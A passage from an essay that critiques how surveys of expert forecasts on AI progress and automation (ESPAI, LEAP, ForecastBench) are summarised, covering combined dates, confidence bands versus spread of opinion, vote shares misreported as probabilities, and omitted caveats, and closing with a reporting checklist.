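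More recently, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what economists and others expected AI to do to growth, employment and inequality. Its summary of ESPAI gives only the 2047 date, although the FAOL question was the one about occupations and the paper is partly about jobs. That date is the year in which the average of all respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%, but the paper calls it a "median estimate", which sounds like the middle respondent's answer. The paper came out in March 2026, more than two years after the survey, and a reader who sees only "2024" in the citation can't tell how old the opinions are.

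### One headline figure or two

Adamczewski thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the authors do, and that publishing two numbers lets people pick the one that suits them. He therefore recommends his combined forecast, which weights HLMI and FAOL equally and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

His recommended summary gives both of those points and the range of opinion around each. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests writing that experts consider the automation of all tasks or occupations unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. In his shortest version, experts think it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That leaves out too much, because it doesn't mention the 40% chance that the combined forecast gives to dates outside that period.

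There is also good reason to keep the two questions apart. Nobody in the survey answered a question about "tasks or occupations", and the two questions are weighted equally only because AI Impacts happened to write two versions. A third version could have moved the result by decades. The combined figure also hides the 69-year gap between the two dates, which is among the best reasons not to rely on either date.

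Combining the HLMI and FAOL forecasts can also mislead people about trends. The combined 50% year from the 2023 survey is 2073, and the published HLMI date from the 2016 survey was 2061. Someone who compared those figures would conclude that researchers had come to expect automation 12 years later, even though the dates for both HLMI and FAOL had moved earlier.

Adamczewski replies that the survey's analysis already blends answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, so anyone who objects to combining different wordings should want those answers separated too. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it could equally be a reason to publish all four results. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining HLMI and FAOL is an improvement, and he wants the separate results to remain available. A combined figure seems reasonable in a headline if the two original dates appear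 directly below it.

### The margin of error and the spread of opinion

Graphs of the ESPAI results usually show a narrow band around the average curve, which is the 95% confidence interval for the average. The authors calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents and averaging each one. Adamczewski notes that the authors interpret the band correctly but worries that casual readers may think it contains 95% of researchers' opinions. A band containing 95% of opinions would cover almost the entire graph.

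For the 2023 question about HLMI within 20 years, the margin of error on the average was much narrower than the spread of individual answers. About 850 people answered, and their average was 35%. If the standard deviation of their answers was about 30 percentage points, the margin of error on that average is about 2 points either way. But 15% of respondents gave a probability of 4% or less, and another 15% gave 75% or more.

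Adamczewski replaces the confidence band with a shaded area showing the middle half of individual curves.

| | By 2048 | By 2103 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of full automation | 20% | 80% |
| Middle half of responses | 1% to 60% | 25% to 100% |

Even for 2103, a quarter of the responses put the chance at 25% or lower. He tried showing the middle 70% and 80% instead, but those areas filled so much of the graph that readers could learn very little from them.

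Part of this spread comes from mixing answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. This is another reason to publish the ranges for the two questions separately.

A third kind of range shows how unsure each person is. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. Some of their graphs show only how the experts' median forecasts differ, with a warning that the bands are not confidence intervals. The bands also leave out some outcomes that experts consider plausible. If "variation" here means variance,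 a band based on disagreement alone would be only about 71% as wide as one that also included individual uncertainty.

### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, included a question about the general speed of AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it for that.

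| Scenario | Software | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can |
| Rapid | AI outperforms every freelance software engineer | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

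Panellists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts forecast 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The report, published on 10 November 2025, presented these shares as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The institute repeated this in a post on the EA Forum. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had never been asked for a probability. Bouchard gave the example of an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of becoming president. His chance could be 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the forecaster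 is about the vote.

An expected share can be turned into a chance only with more information. Let r be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

The table shows what an answer of 23% could mean.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expert's probability of rapid progress (r) |
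|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 23% | 23% | could be anything |

The report's wording was correct only for experts in the first row, who expect the whole panel to judge correctly. The expert in the last row thinks the panel will split the same way whatever AI does, so that expert's answer contains no information about AI. The 23% is also not the chance that "rapid" will win the vote, since an expert who was certain of a split of 28%, 49% and 23% would give "rapid" no chance of winning.

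One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard within days, agreeing that the results should describe each scenario as the "best matching" one, but at first defended calling them probabilities. The author argued that rewarding people for predicting a group's later judgement is an established way to score questions with no objective answer. That justifies asking experts to predict the panel's judgement, but it doesn't make a share of votes a probability. Bouchard credits titotal with persuading the institute, which had changed the report and the forum post by 2 December. In the new version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

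The correction reached at least some later readers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording in a summary that December. But a copy of the November version, with the old wording, is still online, and people who find it first will probably repeat the mistake.

The error had already led an institute employee, who had answered the survey as a forecaster, to urge Bouchard to raise a very low estimate for AGI because of the 23%. The employee largely withdrew that advice after realising that the question was about votes. If someone who had answered the question could misremember it, others may have misread it while answering. Rewording the report can't fix this, because nobody knows which panellists gave a share of votes and which gave their own probability.

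### No option below "slow"

Bouchard originally complained about the choice of scenarios. Panellists had no option for AI that barely improved, and Bouchard considered even the slow scenario close to AGI. Offering it as the minimum might have led people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

The institute's defenders pointed out that the question asked for the best match, so someone who expected stagnation could still choose "slow". The options did therefore cover every outcome, but the 28% combines stagnation with the considerable progress the scenario describes, and the answers don't show how much belongs to each. The original report made this worse by describing the slow scenario as a "plateau" with "few improvements in capabilities relative to today".

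People also disagreed about how demanding the slow scenario was. Bouchard considered it nearly AGI, while some panellists thought AI had already achieved it. The claim that the scenario was extreme looks much weaker now, at least for software. By May 2026 the Mythos preview could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while the slow scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour jobs by the end of 2030. The robotics part is less certain, since Metaculus forecasters in late 2025 did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

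The answers may still be biased. One commenter, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that panellists can't have been strongly influenced, because they gave "slow" only 28% and so evidently didn't find it an unreasonable minimum. Bouchard replied that if 95% had gone to "slow", people could have argued that panellists had seen through the wording. Since the wording could be defended whatever the result, the 28% is not evidence that it had little influence. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios matters would require giving a random half of the panel a second version with a lower option. The report's author replied that more scenarios would make the survey longer, which also harms the quality of answers, and that LEAP was already testing the effects of wording.

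Karger and colleagues later used the same three scenarios, again with no option below "slow", but this time respondents gave probabilities. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. They were still predicting what a panel of experts would decide, but the caption of the main graph describes their answers as the chance that each scenario will most closely describe the real world. Comparing the 14% with LEAP's 23% doesn't show that economists are more sceptical than LEAP's experts, since the 14% is a probability and the 23% is a share of votes.

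### Caveats that did not reach the summary

A summary can also report the correct date without explaining what it means. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) responds to one such summary, a February 2026 blog post by the Forecasting Research Institute. The post reported forecasts of when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and the post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

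Good Judgment objected that the post had left out important caveats from the full report. The human score on ForecastBench dates from 2024, many of the questions reward access to data more than judgement, and several AI systems get a new attempt every two weeks. One respondent expected a system to pass eventually by luck. A 2% chance of a lucky pass in each round would give about a 41% chance of at least one within a year. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates therefore did not think passing the test would mean much.

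Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down this milestone. The blog post also acknowledged that people disagreed about the milestone's significance. Even so, a reader who saw only "bullish" and "2028" would have misunderstood what these forecasters believed.

Definitions can change within a page. In its post about the April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text, but with "the top human performance", a higher standard, in a footnote. The median year of 2050 is for the main text's definition, so anyone who used the footnote's definition would attach that year to a harder milestone.

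### What a reported timeline should state

- The milestone as respondents saw it, because the institute's post gave two definitions of AGI.
- The results for every version of the question, because six of seven articles left out the later ESPAI date.
- When the survey took place, because papers still cite opinions from 2023 as if they were current.
- Whether the number is a probability, a share of votes or something else, because LEAP's "23% chance" was a share of votes.
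- Any condition attached to the date, because LEAP's heading "by 2050" left out the 20% chance that the panel would not agree before 2100 that AGI exists.
- How the organisers combined the answers, because 2047 was not the median researcher's estimate.
- At least two points on the distribution and the spread of individual answers, because readers can mistake a narrow confidence band for agreement.
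- The options that respondents could choose from, because LEAP's 28% for "slow" also covered anything slower.
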